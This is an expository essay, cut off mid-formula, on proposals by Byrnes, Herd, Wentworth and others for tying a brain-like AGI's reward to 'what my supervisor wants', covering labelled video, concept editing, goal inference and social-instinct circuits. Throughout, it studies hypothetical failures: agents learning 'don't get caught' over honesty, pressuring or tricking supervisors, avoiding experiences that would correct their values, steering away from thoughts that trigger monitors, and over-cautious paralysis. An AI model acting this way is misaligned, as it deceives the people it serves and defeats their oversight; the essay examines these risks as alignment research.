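Byrnes has proposed using labelled video to connect the reward module to one of the agent's learned concepts. People would go through a large collection of video and mark every moment when someone gets what they want. The agent would watch the same video, and a thought assessor would learn which of the agent's concepts are active at the marked moments, so nobody would have to find the concept by hand. Byrnes has also proposed a more direct method, in which programmers find the concept in a trained agent and set its value themselves. His main example of a target was "human flourishing". An assistance game would need a target something like "what my supervisor wants", with the person in the living room as the supervisor.

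### Labelling and direct editing

To use labelled video, the programmers would do the following:

1. They let the agent watch a great deal of video, so that its world model forms concepts of people and their aims.
2. Raters label each moment 1 if the person giving the instructions is getting what she wants, and 0 if she isn't.
3. While the agent watches, the assessor takes in the agent's current thought and predicts the label. Supervised learning corrects its mistakes, so it comes to respond to whichever concepts predict the label best.
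4. The programmers write the reward module so that the assessor's output is the reward.
5. They turn off the labels, freeze the assessor and put the agent to work.

The assessor scores thoughts, so it can score plans as well as clips. If the agent thinks of shelving the books before guests arrive and expects that she would want this, the thought should activate the same concept as the clips did and get a high score.

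Direct editing comes from a plan that Byrnes published in 2023 and himself called mediocre. He compares it to what happens when someone's greatest hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The admirer starts gazing at the moon, might volunteer for a lunar mission, and would oppose a villain who wanted to blow it up. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so raising the value of "the moon" changes the appeal of every thought that contains it. For the agent, the steps would be:

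1. The programmers train the agent until it understands ordinary speech. By then it needs some concept of what a person wants, because it could not follow a conversation otherwise.
2. They record which parts of the world model are active when a character in a video talks about what someone wants. Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, describes another way, which is to ask the agent to think about the concept and freeze it in mid-thought.
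3. They check the candidate by looking at when else it is active and what it connects to.
4. They give it a very high value and set all other values to zero.
5. They restart the agent and limit later learning so that no other value can rival this one.

If all its other values were zero, the agent would recharge its battery only if it worked out each time that a flat battery would stop it from doing what she wants. Byrnes thinks a real agent also needs to attach value directly to useful habits. He would therefore let the old values fade gradually while the agent acquires new ones for whatever helps it achieve the main goal. The agent might then come to care about tidy shelves for their own sake, but he expects a useful step to gain less value than the goal it serves.

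The edit must also come after the agent has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two, and suggests keeping the agent isolated or letting it learn only by watching until the edit is done.

One of his conditions for a target is that it must be a single concept that the agent can match to real situations. "What my supervisor wants" meets this condition fairly well. He rejected "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, because the only things it resembles in his mind are philosophical essays and thought experiments. What a person wants is a much more familiar idea. But the agent would value the concept highly wherever it occurred. Someone who loves the moon may collect moon-themed trading cards, and an agent that loves what its supervisor wants might catalogue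 her wishes, or encourage her to want more things that are easy to grant.

### What she wants and what she says she wants

Labels can only separate two concepts in cases where the concepts give different answers. Suppose the raters label 10,000 clips. In 9,800 of them, what the person says she wants is also what she wants. In the other 200 the two differ. For example, a host tells her guest that she would love him to stay for another hour, while glancing at the clock. If the raters go by what people say, the two possible assessors do as follows:

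| What the assessor responds to | Labels it matches | Labels it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What she says she wants | 10,000 | 0 |
| What she wants | 9,800 | 200 |

Training reduces the number of misses, so it favours the wrong concept. A learner that began with even odds and assumed that raters slip 1% of the time would multiply the odds on "says" by 99 for each of the 200 clips, so after only three of them the odds would be nearly a million to one. Even a million clips from the same raters would only add evidence for the wrong concept. Testing the assessor on new clips labelled by the same raters would not reveal the mistake either, because the wrong assessor would score 100% and the right one 98%.

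If the raters threw out the 200 difficult clips, both "wants" and "says she wants" would match all 9,800 remaining labels, and the result would depend on which concept the agent found easier to learn. Byrnes considers a similar pair in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". He doubts that the first is simpler, since both require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that an agent would learn the second one first, because people's immediate reactions depend on whether they notice that they are being misled. "Says she wants" has the same advantage over "wants", since the recording contains her words but not her wishes.

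Better raters would only partly solve the problem. Suppose they see through the politeness in 120 of the 200 clips. "Wants" now contradicts 80 labels and "says" contradicts 120, so the right concept fits the labels better than "says" does. But a third concept, "what the raters will mark", fits every label. Wentworth described this possibility in 2020. He hoped that a model of human values would be simpler than a model of how the data was collected, and that adding noise during training would make the agent settle on the simpler model. In this case the noise would have to hide the pattern in the raters' 80 mistakes without also hiding the 120 clips that distinguish "wants" from "says".

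The most useful clips would be ones that later show what the person wanted. If the host closes the door behind her guest and sighs with relief, a rater who has watched to the end can correct the earlier label. Scripted scenes could also be used, because the writer decides what each character wants, much as Laidlaw and colleagues decided which house each of their players was building. The agent would then need to understand that the characters, unlike its supervisor, are fictional. Byrnes thinks this may require some training in the real world with a robot body, which would make the agent slower and more expensive to develop.

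Labels have one great advantage over observed behaviour, which is that they can convey assumptions about what is reasonable to want. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's wants from her failings without such assumptions, and raters already share many of them. If raters saw a tired woman leave a book on the table every evening, many would say that she wants a clear table but is too tired to clear it. Their labels would pass that judgement on to the assessor, along with their errors.

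An error rate of 2% on the clips can also become much larger in use, because the clips are a sample of ordinary life, while an agent that plans will look for whatever scores highest. If the assessor responds to what she says, the agent can raise its score by asking about the old letters while she is on the telephone and likely to say yes to anything.

Byrnes thinks an agent with either concept would not deceive itself into believing that the host wants whatever it happens to be doing. Self-deception would have to start as a plan, and the agent would judge that plan by its current values. Someone who loves the moon, for example, would not arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A reader objected that people constantly deceive themselves like this, and that nobody can care about happiness if they can't tell a real smile from a forced one. Byrnes replied that valuing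 the wrong thing is different from being mistaken about the right thing. An agent that values what the host wants has a reason to correct its mistake if it takes her politeness at face value, whereas one that values what she says has no such reason, because it has made no mistake by its own standards.

### From Alice's lie to the agent's own

In most video, somebody other than the agent is acting. If the clips show Alice deceiving Bob and the raters mark this as bad, the agent may learn to dislike deception no matter who does it. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that disliked being deceptive itself, but if it disliked other people being deceptive, he would want someone to shut it off before it got out of human control and killed everybody. He uses the term "first-person problem" for the difficulty of getting from labelled examples of other people's conduct to preferences about the agent's own.

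This was one of his reasons for choosing "human flourishing" over "I am being helpful" in 2023. A video can show flourishing, but programmers could only record what happens inside the agent when it is sincerely helpful if it were already sincerely helpful. They also could not tell from its actions whether it was sincere or was pretending for some other purpose.

"What my supervisor wants" lies between these two. The programmers could use video of the particular woman in the living room, so that the concept refers to her wishes and not to those of bosses and customers in general. The payoff in an assistance game is also impersonal, because the assistant gains when things go well by her standards, whoever brings this about. The agent's main goal could therefore come from third-person examples. But an agent with only that goal would care whether her wishes were fulfilled and not how it behaved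 along the way, so it might lie to her sister if that got the woman what she wanted.

Byrnes wants early AGIs to regard harm they cause as much worse than harm that merely happens. He expects this to make them cautious and inclined to do nothing when in doubt. He also thinks such a rule is fairly hard to evade, since someone who builds a robot that robs a bank cannot convincingly deny involvement in the robbery. He accepts that caring too much about one's own part in events has drawbacks, such as people competing for credit and avoiding blame.

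Byrnes sees two ways to get such preferences from labels. If programmers could find how the agent represents itself in its world model, they might be able to put the agent in Alice's place and have the assessor learn from that, but nobody has worked out how to do this. Otherwise, they could let the agent act and label what it does, which Byrnes calls scary. Its actions could be dangerous, and raters can only mark the lies they notice. Every lie they miss goes into the training data as an example of honesty, so "I was caught lying" fits the labels better than "I lied". He considers whether it might be enough for the agent to want both to be honest and to avoid getting caught, but he has little confidence in this either.

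### Several assessors and one score

If no single assessor is reliable, the programmers could train several. Byrnes suggests safety assessors for concepts such as "this plan involves me being helpful", "this plan does not involve deceiving or manipulating anyone" and "this plan does not involve anyone getting hurt". Others could track a task, such as designing a better solar panel. The reward module must then combine their outputs into one number.

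Adding them up would let a very high score on one outweigh bad scores on the rest. Suppose the agent compares asking the person about her letters with talking her into recycling them by a trick, and that positive scores are good and negative ones bad:

| | What she wants | Honesty | No one gets hurt | Plain sum | Sum with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 |
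| Trick her | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 | −2.4 |

The trick has the higher plain sum. The last column shows the sum after replacing each score x with 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1 but falls quickly when x is negative. This reverses the order. Byrnes expects that something like this transformation will be necessary, perhaps with minimum scores that a plan must reach on every safety assessor before the agent can consider it. In this example, a minimum of zero for honesty would rule out the trick.

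How much safety this adds depends on whether the assessors make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assessors wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. If their mistakes were independent, only one harmful plan in a million would pass all three, and an agent that considered ten million harmful plans would find about ten that passed. If all three made the same mistakes, it would find 100,000. Assessors trained by the same raters on the same clips would probably share many mistakes, since a rater fooled by a smooth talker will mark the scene as honest, harmless and welcome.

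Byrnes also suggests assessors that programmers would use only for monitoring, with no effect on the reward. There could be 30,000 of them, one for every word in a dictionary, each trained to detect whether the current thought relates to that word. If a plan scored high on "what she wants" and the assessor for "pretend" was also active, the programmers would have a reason to look more closely. He guesses that all 30,000 might add only about 1% to the agent's computation.

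He has also wondered whether an assessor for helpfulness would be enough by itself. A helpful agent would be honest because people want honesty, and it would design solar panels if its supervisor asked for them, so "what my supervisor wants" could cover the other aims too. But if that one assessor had learned "what she says she wants" instead, there would be no other check on the agent.

### When to stop labelling

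The programmers also have to decide whether to keep labelling once the agent is at work. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning processes in a brain-like agent, one that improves its beliefs and one that changes what it wants. The agent has to keep updating its beliefs, because it would be of little use if it stopped learning about the world. The programmers could slow or turn off the process that changes what it wants.

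If they keep it on, the agent's values become an increasingly accurate prediction of whatever the labels reward. In the living room, the labels would come from the supervisor, so the agent would have a reason to pressure her, as it would with the remote control. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AGI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it positive feedback. He compares the pressure towards such methods to a river flowing to the sea, because if programmers block one route, the learning will tend to find another.

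Freezing the assessor leaves it with the same weakness as a connection made by hand, because the agent's concepts keep changing. If the agent later learns to tell what the human wants from what she says she wants, nothing guarantees that the value will end up attached to what she wants. New situations can also fit only part of a concept that used to work well. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AGI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by helping someone and conflicts with the rest. New technology would produce stranger cases.

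Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because the concepts seem so clear to them. When people judge whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own feelings about it, and the term seems to extend naturally to the new case. He says the same of words like "helpfulness". An agent without human feelings would have only its learned associations, so it could make mistakes that any person would consider obvious.

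The concept of wanting may be especially unstable. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the everyday idea depends on people being hard to predict. An observer can't predict exactly how someone will reach for a cup but can predict that they will end up drinking the coffee, and so says that they want it. People also tend to think that a wish starts with the person who has it and has no earlier cause. An agent that modelled its supervisor very well could trace her wish for a tidy room to a telephone call from her mother, a poor night's sleep and a remark that the agent itself made at breakfast. The more of these causes it knew, the less sense it would make to ask what she wanted independently of them. The concept may survive better than he fears, since people who believe that every wish has causes still talk about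 what their friends want, but human feelings help them keep the concept, and the agent might not have those feelings.

Stopping early, before the agent learns to exploit the labels, would avoid both dangers if the agent learned the right concept first. In the example of the 10,000 clips, it would probably learn "says she wants" first, so there might be no good moment to stop. The programmers could instead freeze the assessor and occasionally bring the agent back for more labelled video, which Byrnes has also suggested. This would help the assessor keep up with new concepts, but each session would repeat the raters' mistakes.

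An agent that understood its own training could also avoid experiences that would change its values, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become someone who craves them. This would be good if the agent already valued what the human wants. But if it valued what its supervisor says, it would have a reason to avoid the labelled clips that might teach it the difference.

Byrnes restated the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He admits that he kept switching between approaches, rejecting one because of the first danger and another because of the second. He now leans mostly towards continuing to update, because people do the same. He would also delay some of the worst changes by having the agent think and advise instead of deploying new technology, though he believes that hard thinking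 about philosophy could disrupt its concepts even if the outside world stayed the same.

### The case for trying it

Herd has defended direct editing as one of a few alignment plans specific enough to count as plans. He stresses its low "alignment tax", meaning the extra effort and resources needed to make a system safe. The method applies to a type of AI that people may build anyway, and it takes little additional design or computing. Developers might therefore adopt it voluntarily, without the international coordination that more demanding plans would need. It also uses the agent's own understanding to define the goal, so nobody has to define what a person wants. Wentworth proposed something similar in 2022 for networks that learn to search for ways to reach a goal. His proposal was to find where the network represents its goal and replace that goal with a better one.

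The plan requires programmers to pause training when the agent understands people but can't yet escape their control. Herd considered this achievable because deep networks improve fairly predictably, at least until they begin to direct their own learning. He had found no convincing argument that the plan would fail, and did not think a list of possible failures was enough reason to dismiss it. But he described the result as an "initial loose alignment" and left open whether it would last in an agent that keeps learning and can modify itself. Even with plans like this, he put the chance of a catastrophe at roughly 50%. He also worried that a promising but untested plan would give developers an excuse to go faster.

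A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gave a different reason for optimism. Language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions picked up from text and training. The reader also thought that human morality comes more from culture and reasoning, which an AI can learn, than from innate drives. Byrnes had anticipated part of this argument in a footnote. He wrote that such models do well on strange futures because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those futures are not really new to them, whereas the present world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. The success of language models is still some evidence that a learned concept can extend well beyond its first examples, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent plans to maximise a score based on such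 a concept.

Byrnes has become less hopeful about his own plan. In 2023 he said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, and he thought this made him more optimistic than some of his colleagues. By December 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he saw severe problems that might have no solution. His main objection was that the plan seems to conflict with continuous learning and with the need to extend concepts to new situations. He was also uneasy about building an agent whose motives would be unlike those of any human or animal. He prefers an alternative based on innate social drives, though he thinks it has severe problems too.

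*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is more specific about which goals he thinks programmers could install in an agent that pursues them single-mindedly. The goal would have to be close to a single concept, concrete, tied to some immediate and clear signal, or related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated goal described in words, such as what an idealised version of humanity would want if it knew more. By that standard, programmers might be able to install the goal "my supervisor is pleased with my answer", but he expects that an agent with this goal would at best try to please and convince her, whether or not the answer was right. If the goal were for her to be pleased in the long run, he expects that the agent would try to take over the world and brainwash her.

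## Are there ways to reach that concept without labelled examples?

Labels reproduce the mistakes of the people who write them, so it would help if a program could find the concept "what the human wants" without them. It could search the world model for things that behave like agents and infer what they are trying to achieve. It could also compare the world model with another that people can read. Or programmers could copy whatever makes people care about each other, since a child comes to care how her mother feels without anyone labelling her experiences.

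### Searching the world model for an agent

In *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), three researchers working under Wentworth proposed a program that finds the human inside the world model and infers her goals. They assumed that the first AGI would resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and searches it for good moves, but with a much larger model and a better search. The search is ordinary code. It looks for actions that score highly on a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events, and programmers can supply that function separately. The proposal has these steps:

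1. The world model learns only to predict what it will observe next. It describes the world at each moment in latent variables of its own.
2. Meanwhile, an "Agentometer" looks for agents in the model, and another program picks out the operator, the person the AGI should serve. Together they give a probability to each policy that the operator might be following.
3. A "Utiliscope" converts these into probabilities for the operator's possible utility functions. Each function scores sequences of the model's latent states, so nobody has to translate her goals into the agent's terms.
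4. Once the estimate is good enough, the programmers connect the search, which picks the actions whose predicted results score highest.
5. The world model keeps learning, and the estimate of her goals should improve with it.

A mathematical definition of an agent takes the place of the labels. For a policy π and a utility function U, the researchers define the agent's intelligence as

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, judged by U)

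If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10. The probability of each utility function is then

P(U) ∝ 2^g(π | U) × 2^(−K(U))

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. The formula favours goals that are simple and that the person is good at achieving.

Take the tired woman who wants clear tables. Suppose that a full description of her behaviour takes 100 bits, and that a random policy is less likely the longer its description, so hers has a probability of 2^(−100). With invented but consistent numbers, her possible goals might compare as follows:

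| Possible goal | K(U) | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tables | 20 | 30 | 1,024 |
| Clear tables, except when she is tired | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Whatever she does | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clutter | 21 | about 0 | about 1 in 2 million |

Adding the exception for tiredness takes 15 bits and raises g by only 10, so the formula treats the books she leaves out as lapses. It also rules out clutter as her goal, because almost any random policy would produce more clutter than she does. The formula relies on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want, which avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The researchers acknowledge that Shah and colleagues made roughly the same assumption when they started from a near-optimal planner.

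The result also depends on where the random policies come from. Suppose there were 2^1000 possible policies, all equally likely. Only one would match her behaviour exactly, so "whatever she does" would have a g of 1,000 and a weight of 2^900. It would easily beat "clear tables" unless almost no other policy cleared tables as well as she does. The researchers suggest penalising goals with very high values of g, since people are capable but not perfect. One of them later came to see the choice of priors as a big problem for the whole approach.

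The measure of intelligence comes from Kosoy's work, and the researchers describe their proposal as a simpler and much less rigorous version of her PreDCA. Her theory has its own method for finding agents, the bridge transform, which uses an agent's beliefs about the physical world to work out which computations are running there. Roughly, a computation is running if those beliefs would rule out its giving any other output. PreDCA then looks for agents that helped cause the AGI to exist, which should include the AGI's operator and exclude most other things.

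The weakest step is applying this to a learned neural network. The researchers say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in such a model. Besides finding the operator's policy, the program must be able to replace it in the model with random ones, because the formula compares her policy with others. The researchers hoped that natural abstractions might help, or that training could force a network to represent agents in a recognisable form. They ran a small example of the inference, but it used very few policies, environments and utility functions, and had a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

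Even a working Agentometer would detect many agents besides the operator. Chess programs have simpler goals than people and are better at achieving them, and the researchers worry that evolution and thermometers might also count as agents. The program that recognises the operator must therefore be very reliable. It would probably need some labelled pictures or recordings of her, although it is much easier to label who she is correctly than to label what she wants.

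One reader asked why anyone with an Agentometer would still need the formula, since programmers could see which agent became active in the AGI's world model when it talked to the operator, and read off that agent's preferences. The reader wondered whether the worry was that a very capable AGI might stop representing the operator as an agent, but pointed out that the Agentometer would then fail too. Byrnes similarly fears that an agent that can trace every wish to its causes might stop using the concept of wanting.

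A brain-like agent also chooses actions differently from the assumed design. It uses a learned planner and acts on learned values, so programmers could put the inferred utility function in the reward module but could not make the agent search for whatever maximised it. The agent might learn to value something else that had merely accompanied high scores.

### Matching the world model to one that people can read

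Byrnes has sketched another approach, which starts from a reference model whose entries people can already read. His example is Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of concepts that people have labelled. A program would try to match entries in the reference model to those in the agent's world model. If it found the counterpart of "what a person wants", the reward module could refer to that entry.

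He takes some hope from machine translation. Programs can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated sentences. One method places each language's words on a map, with words that occur in similar contexts close together, and then looks for a way to lay one map over the other so that the patterns match. In both languages, the word for milk is close to the words for cow and drink, so the program can match the two words for milk by their positions. The agent's world model might similarly contain an unlabelled entry with strong links to doorbells, coats and extra cups, and those links alone could identify it as the counterpart of "guest".

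Byrnes expects such a match to be fuzzy, with several entries on one side corresponding to several on the other and with gaps on both sides. English and French speakers have similar bodies and talk about much the same things, but a hand-written database and a model learned from cameras might divide up the world quite differently. For example, the agent's unspoken expectations about one woman's moods would have no counterpart in Cyc.

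The weakest step for this purpose is telling closely related concepts apart. "What she wants" and "what she says she wants" are both linked to requests, gifts, thanks and disappointment. A program that identifies concepts by their links could easily swap them, as it might swap Monday and Tuesday. But the program could repeat the match whenever the agent's concepts changed, which would take far less work than having people inspect the model again. Byrnes knew of nobody working on the idea and allowed that this might be because it is hopeless. He thought another reason was the lack of a good open reference model to experiment with.

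### Copying how people come to care about each other

Most people care how particular others feel, even when they are out of sight. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this that would solve his symbol grounding problem. He also presents it in a preprint revised in May 2026.

The mechanism begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that react to human faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Each can switch on an innate signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, for example when mating, fighting or raising young. A thought assessor learns which thoughts accompany the signal, so the signal also comes on when someone thinks about an absent friend.

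The innate circuits must then find out how the other person feels. Suppose a man has a tyrannical boss called Zoe. Two of his thought assessors predict the same thing, his own physical tension, but from different information:

- One uses what he sees, and learns only while he is paying attention to it. It learns that he becomes tense when Zoe approaches.
- The other uses his concepts of bodily feelings, and learns only while he is paying attention to his own body. It learns that the concept of feeling tense goes with being tense, which seems trivial.

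When Zoe walks in, the detectors draw his attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. His concepts of bodily feelings can then fit the rest of his thought, which is about her. If she looks tense, his concept of tension activates and the second assessor predicts tension. The signal for another person is on, so the innate circuits can treat this prediction as information about Zoe. The assessor does not learn in that moment, so it keeps the connection it learned from his own feelings.

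The man's own body supplied the labels, so nobody had to mark examples of Zoe being tense or find the concept of Zoe in his cortex. The innate circuits only need to interpret signals they already use for him, such as tension, pain and pleasure.

The same method lets the circuits detect her apparent pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes suggests that they turn it into a reward, which in simplified form is:

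reward = friendliness × importance × her apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance depends on how strongly he reacts when he notices Zoe, and is usually higher for a boss than for a neighbour. If Zoe is a friend, he finds her pleasure rewarding and her displeasure unpleasant. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward, and explores its everyday effects in *Social drives 1* (2025). If she is an enemy, he enjoys her misery. For an AGI, Byrnes would consider fixing friendliness at a positive value.

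The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the other person is thinking about him. Zoe's eye contact or "hello" triggers the detectors while she is thinking about him, so the pleasure she seems to feel is usually about him. He learns to want her to think well of him, and later to take pride in being someone she would admire. This also suggests a way around the first-person problem with labelled video. Byrnes points out that someone whose friends all wear green lipstick may come to want to wear it too, which turns an observation about others into a preference about oneself.

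#### How strong the example is

Humans can care about others, but Byrnes's explanation of how they do is a hypothesis. He considers the detectors and the learned predictors very well established, feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, and calls the reward circuit much more speculative. He doesn't know exactly where in the brain the signal for another person is, but suggests looking for it by tracing the connections out of the face detector and testing their targets one by one.

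Caring may also need no special circuit. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict reward, because another person's pain resembles one's own. If he were right, a brain-like agent might acquire some empathy without help from its programmers. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta. An agent that kept learning would have many chances to learn that the human's headache does not hurt it.

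Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the circuit comes to classify people as friends partly because they are around when good things happen. It does not show that the circuit exists, since ordinary learning could also attach value to another person's smile. Evidence that rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly towards them is also inconclusive. Byrnes says the rats might simply find the sound of a happy rat rewarding.

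Even so, this is the closest we have to a working example of what the programmers need. People have motives directed at other minds, which they understand through models they learned themselves, and these motives usually survive years of further learning. Neither the Agentometer nor the matching program has a comparable example.

#### Building it into an agent

The weakest step in copying the mechanism is giving the agent concepts of human feelings that its reward module can recognise. A human child can learn these concepts from its own feelings, but an agent that has never been tired or embarrassed has no such feelings to train on. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving the agent human-like emotions, having programmers find and label the concepts after the agent has watched videos of people, or writing the concepts by hand. He leans towards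 the second option, which would bring back labelling and inspection, although a list of emotions is shorter and more stable than a list of everything a person might want. Any of these would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which does not exist. An agent built without spite might also misread it in others.

The remaining parts look more practical. Programmers could use existing face and speech detection software to direct the agent's attention to people. The agent could get Sympathy Reward from watching video. Approval Reward would need live conversation, because a person in a recording is not thinking about the agent. Programmers could use a classifier to choose whose approval counts.

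The detectors would still make mistakes about who has feelings that matter, and learning can make those mistakes worse. People sometimes avoid thinking about a person's suffering because it is unpleasant, and may end up treating that person as an object. An agent with the same drive would have the same reason to avoid such thoughts. A reviewer of Byrnes's research programme thought it could be very useful, but doubted that it would produce an explicit version of human values that programmers could write into an AI.

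#### Her feelings and her reward

Caring how the woman in the living room feels is different from maximising her reward in an assistance game. Her reward in the game depends on what happens in the world and on θ, whether or not she ever finds out. Sympathy Reward depends on how the agent thinks she feels. The two can move in opposite directions:

| What the agent does | Her reward in the game | Sympathy Reward |
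|---|---|---|
| Recycles letters she wanted, without her ever noticing | Falls | Stays the same |
| Reminds her, as she asked, to finish a dull tax form | Rises | Falls while she works on it |
| Drugs her into bliss against her wishes | Falls | Rises |

The circuit can't simply track her wishes instead of her feelings. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits can interpret pleasure or tension, but they couldn't use the information that she is looking at a saxophone, because they contain no concept of a saxophone. They couldn't use her preference for tidy rooms either, so it can affect the reward only through how she seems to feel about the room.

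The agent's learned desires could still go beyond the reward, as people's do. Someone who cares about a friend may want her to get the job she hopes for, and help her prepare even if preparing makes her miserable for a week. But the reward would keep training those desires towards pleasant feelings. Byrnes expects a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward to maximise bliss, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin.

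Byrnes would add Approval Reward because in people it produces pride, respect for other people's preferences and a habit of following norms. A person who had internalised those norms would not drug a friend to cheer her up. Sympathy Reward would have to be strong enough to matter but too weak to override everything else, and he does not know how strong that is.

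## Would an agent wired this way behave like the assistant in the game?

If one of these methods works, the reward module gives a high reward whenever the agent's thoughts activate the right concept, "what my supervisor wants", and the agent plans accordingly. On an ordinary evening, it would behave much like the assistant in the game and shelve the books if its supervisor likes clear surfaces. The two could behave differently when her wishes are unclear, or when something, including the agent itself, changes them.

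### Doubt about facts and doubt about concepts

The assistant stores its uncertainty as probabilities and can use them to compute that recycling the letters is worth 2 and waiting for her answer is worth 6.

The wired agent scores each thought. If the score is only an average, recycling the letters gets a 2, and so does a dull plan that is certain to please her a little. To discover that asking is better, the agent has to think of the plan "ask her and do as she says" and foresee both answers. A good planner with a good model of her would often do this. It would imagine her agreeing and being glad, or refusing and keeping her letters, and would score the whole plan at about 6. An attraction to the right concept can therefore lead the agent to value information without anyone programming it to, as long as its doubt is about a fact.

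Byrnes worries more that the agent might be unsure whether the concept applies at all. Suppose the human has told the agent for years never to throw out her letters, and one night, drunk, she tells it to burn them. The agent may know every relevant fact and still be unsure whether burning them is "what she wants", because the examples it learned the concept from did not cover such a case. This cannot happen in the game, because the reward function gives a number for every situation and every θ, and the assistant is unsure only about which θ is true.

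Byrnes suggests some signs that an agent has reached such a case. A thought assessor that can predict a range of values may produce an unusually wide one. Assessors that normally agree may diverge, for example if the order to burn the letters scores well on obedience and badly on harm. The verdict may swing between good and bad as the agent attends to different parts of the plan, much as a person feels torn. Or the world model may settle on an interpretation to which it assigns a very low probability. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor the agent for these signs, but thinks it would be much harder to work out what the agent was unsure about.

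Such signs contain less information than a belief over θ. A wide range of scores shows that the agent is unsure, but not what the alternatives are or which question would separate them. The monitor would also miss confident mistakes. An assessor that had learned "what she says she wants" would show no conflict when she politely agreed to something she hated. The assistant can similarly become certain of the wrong θ if the true one is not on its list.

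### Three responses to an unclear case

Byrnes considers three ways for an agent to respond when the monitor detects an unclear case, but does not think any of them is good.

The most cautious option is to treat doubt as bad. The reward module forces the verdict on the thought to be negative, and the planner drops the thought. The letters stay where they are, for a payoff of 0. An assistant in the game would wait for her decision and get 6, but this agent gives up. It may also give up on asking her, if thinking about the question brings back the same doubt. Byrnes can accept an early AGI that is sometimes paralysed by indecision, as long as it isn't in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane. If it were always paralysed, he expects that its programmers would turn down the caution until it did something useful, and it is unclear whether the remaining caution would keep anyone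 safe.

Programmers could instead write a fixed rule that halts the agent and prints out its neural activity and scores. They would work out what it was thinking about and enter the right value by hand. If they understood it correctly, the letters would again be worth 6. This rule can make the agent more deferential than the assistant in the game. In Neth's example, if Alice's answers are slightly unreliable, Rob books the hotel without asking her. A fixed rule would halt Rob whenever the monitor detected doubt, without calculating whether asking her was worthwhile.

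Byrnes calls his version of this rule slightly silly, mainly because interpretability tools will probably not be good enough. People can look at a picture that puzzles an image classifier, but an agent's half-formed plan may mean nothing to them. Byrnes does not discuss the risk that, if halts reduce the agent's reward, ordinary learning will steer its planner away from thoughts that set off the monitor, whether or not those thoughts are safe.

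The last response is to make the agent want to ask. People trying to help a friend check what the friend meant without a monitor telling them to. An agent with this motive could choose a useful question, pick a good moment, and learn how often its supervisor likes being interrupted. This comes closest to the game, where the assistant asks because the answer helps it serve her. But the wish to ask is also learned and may be wrong. It has its own unclear cases, such as a drunk or confused supervisor, or a leading question. If the agent words the question so that she always says yes, asking is worth only 2, the same as recycling the letters without asking.

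| Response | Payoff for the letters | What still protects her if the agent's motives are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat doubt as bad | 0 | The monitor and the forced negative verdict, until programmers weaken them |
| Halt and ask by a fixed rule | 6, if the programmers understand the agent's thoughts | The monitor and the programmers' judgement |
| Want to ask | 6 after a fair question, 2 after one that always gets a yes | Nothing outside the motives themselves |

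Researchers disagree about whether an agent that wants to help could correct errors in its own preferences. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a helpful agent would keep editing its preferences in directions that people would like, so an agent that started out roughly right would improve. Byrnes doubts this, because an agent whose idea of what it means to want something had drifted would use the drifted idea to look for mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful agents to care about outcomes in a way that conflicts with accepting correction. Byrnes does not accept that argument either, because an agent could care about outcomes and also about how it behaves. He is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

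He would like an agent that gathers information to reduce its doubt and stays very cautious about any doubt that remains. For the letters, the reward module could veto recycling until she answers and still allow the agent to ask. But the module would need to recognise a fair question, and its code contains no such concept.

### Wanting what she has wanted before

The assistant shelves books only because it believes she wants them shelved, so its plan changes when that belief changes. A brain-like agent also learns to value concepts that accompany reward, so it could come to want the particular things she has wanted in the past. The following calculation illustrates how, but it is based on a textbook learning rule rather than an experiment, and a real brain-like agent might learn differently.

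Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction towards what happens next. Let the value of a thought be the sum of the weights of the concepts active in it. Each weight that can still change is adjusted, whenever its concept is active, by

change = α × (reward + value of the next thought − value of this thought)

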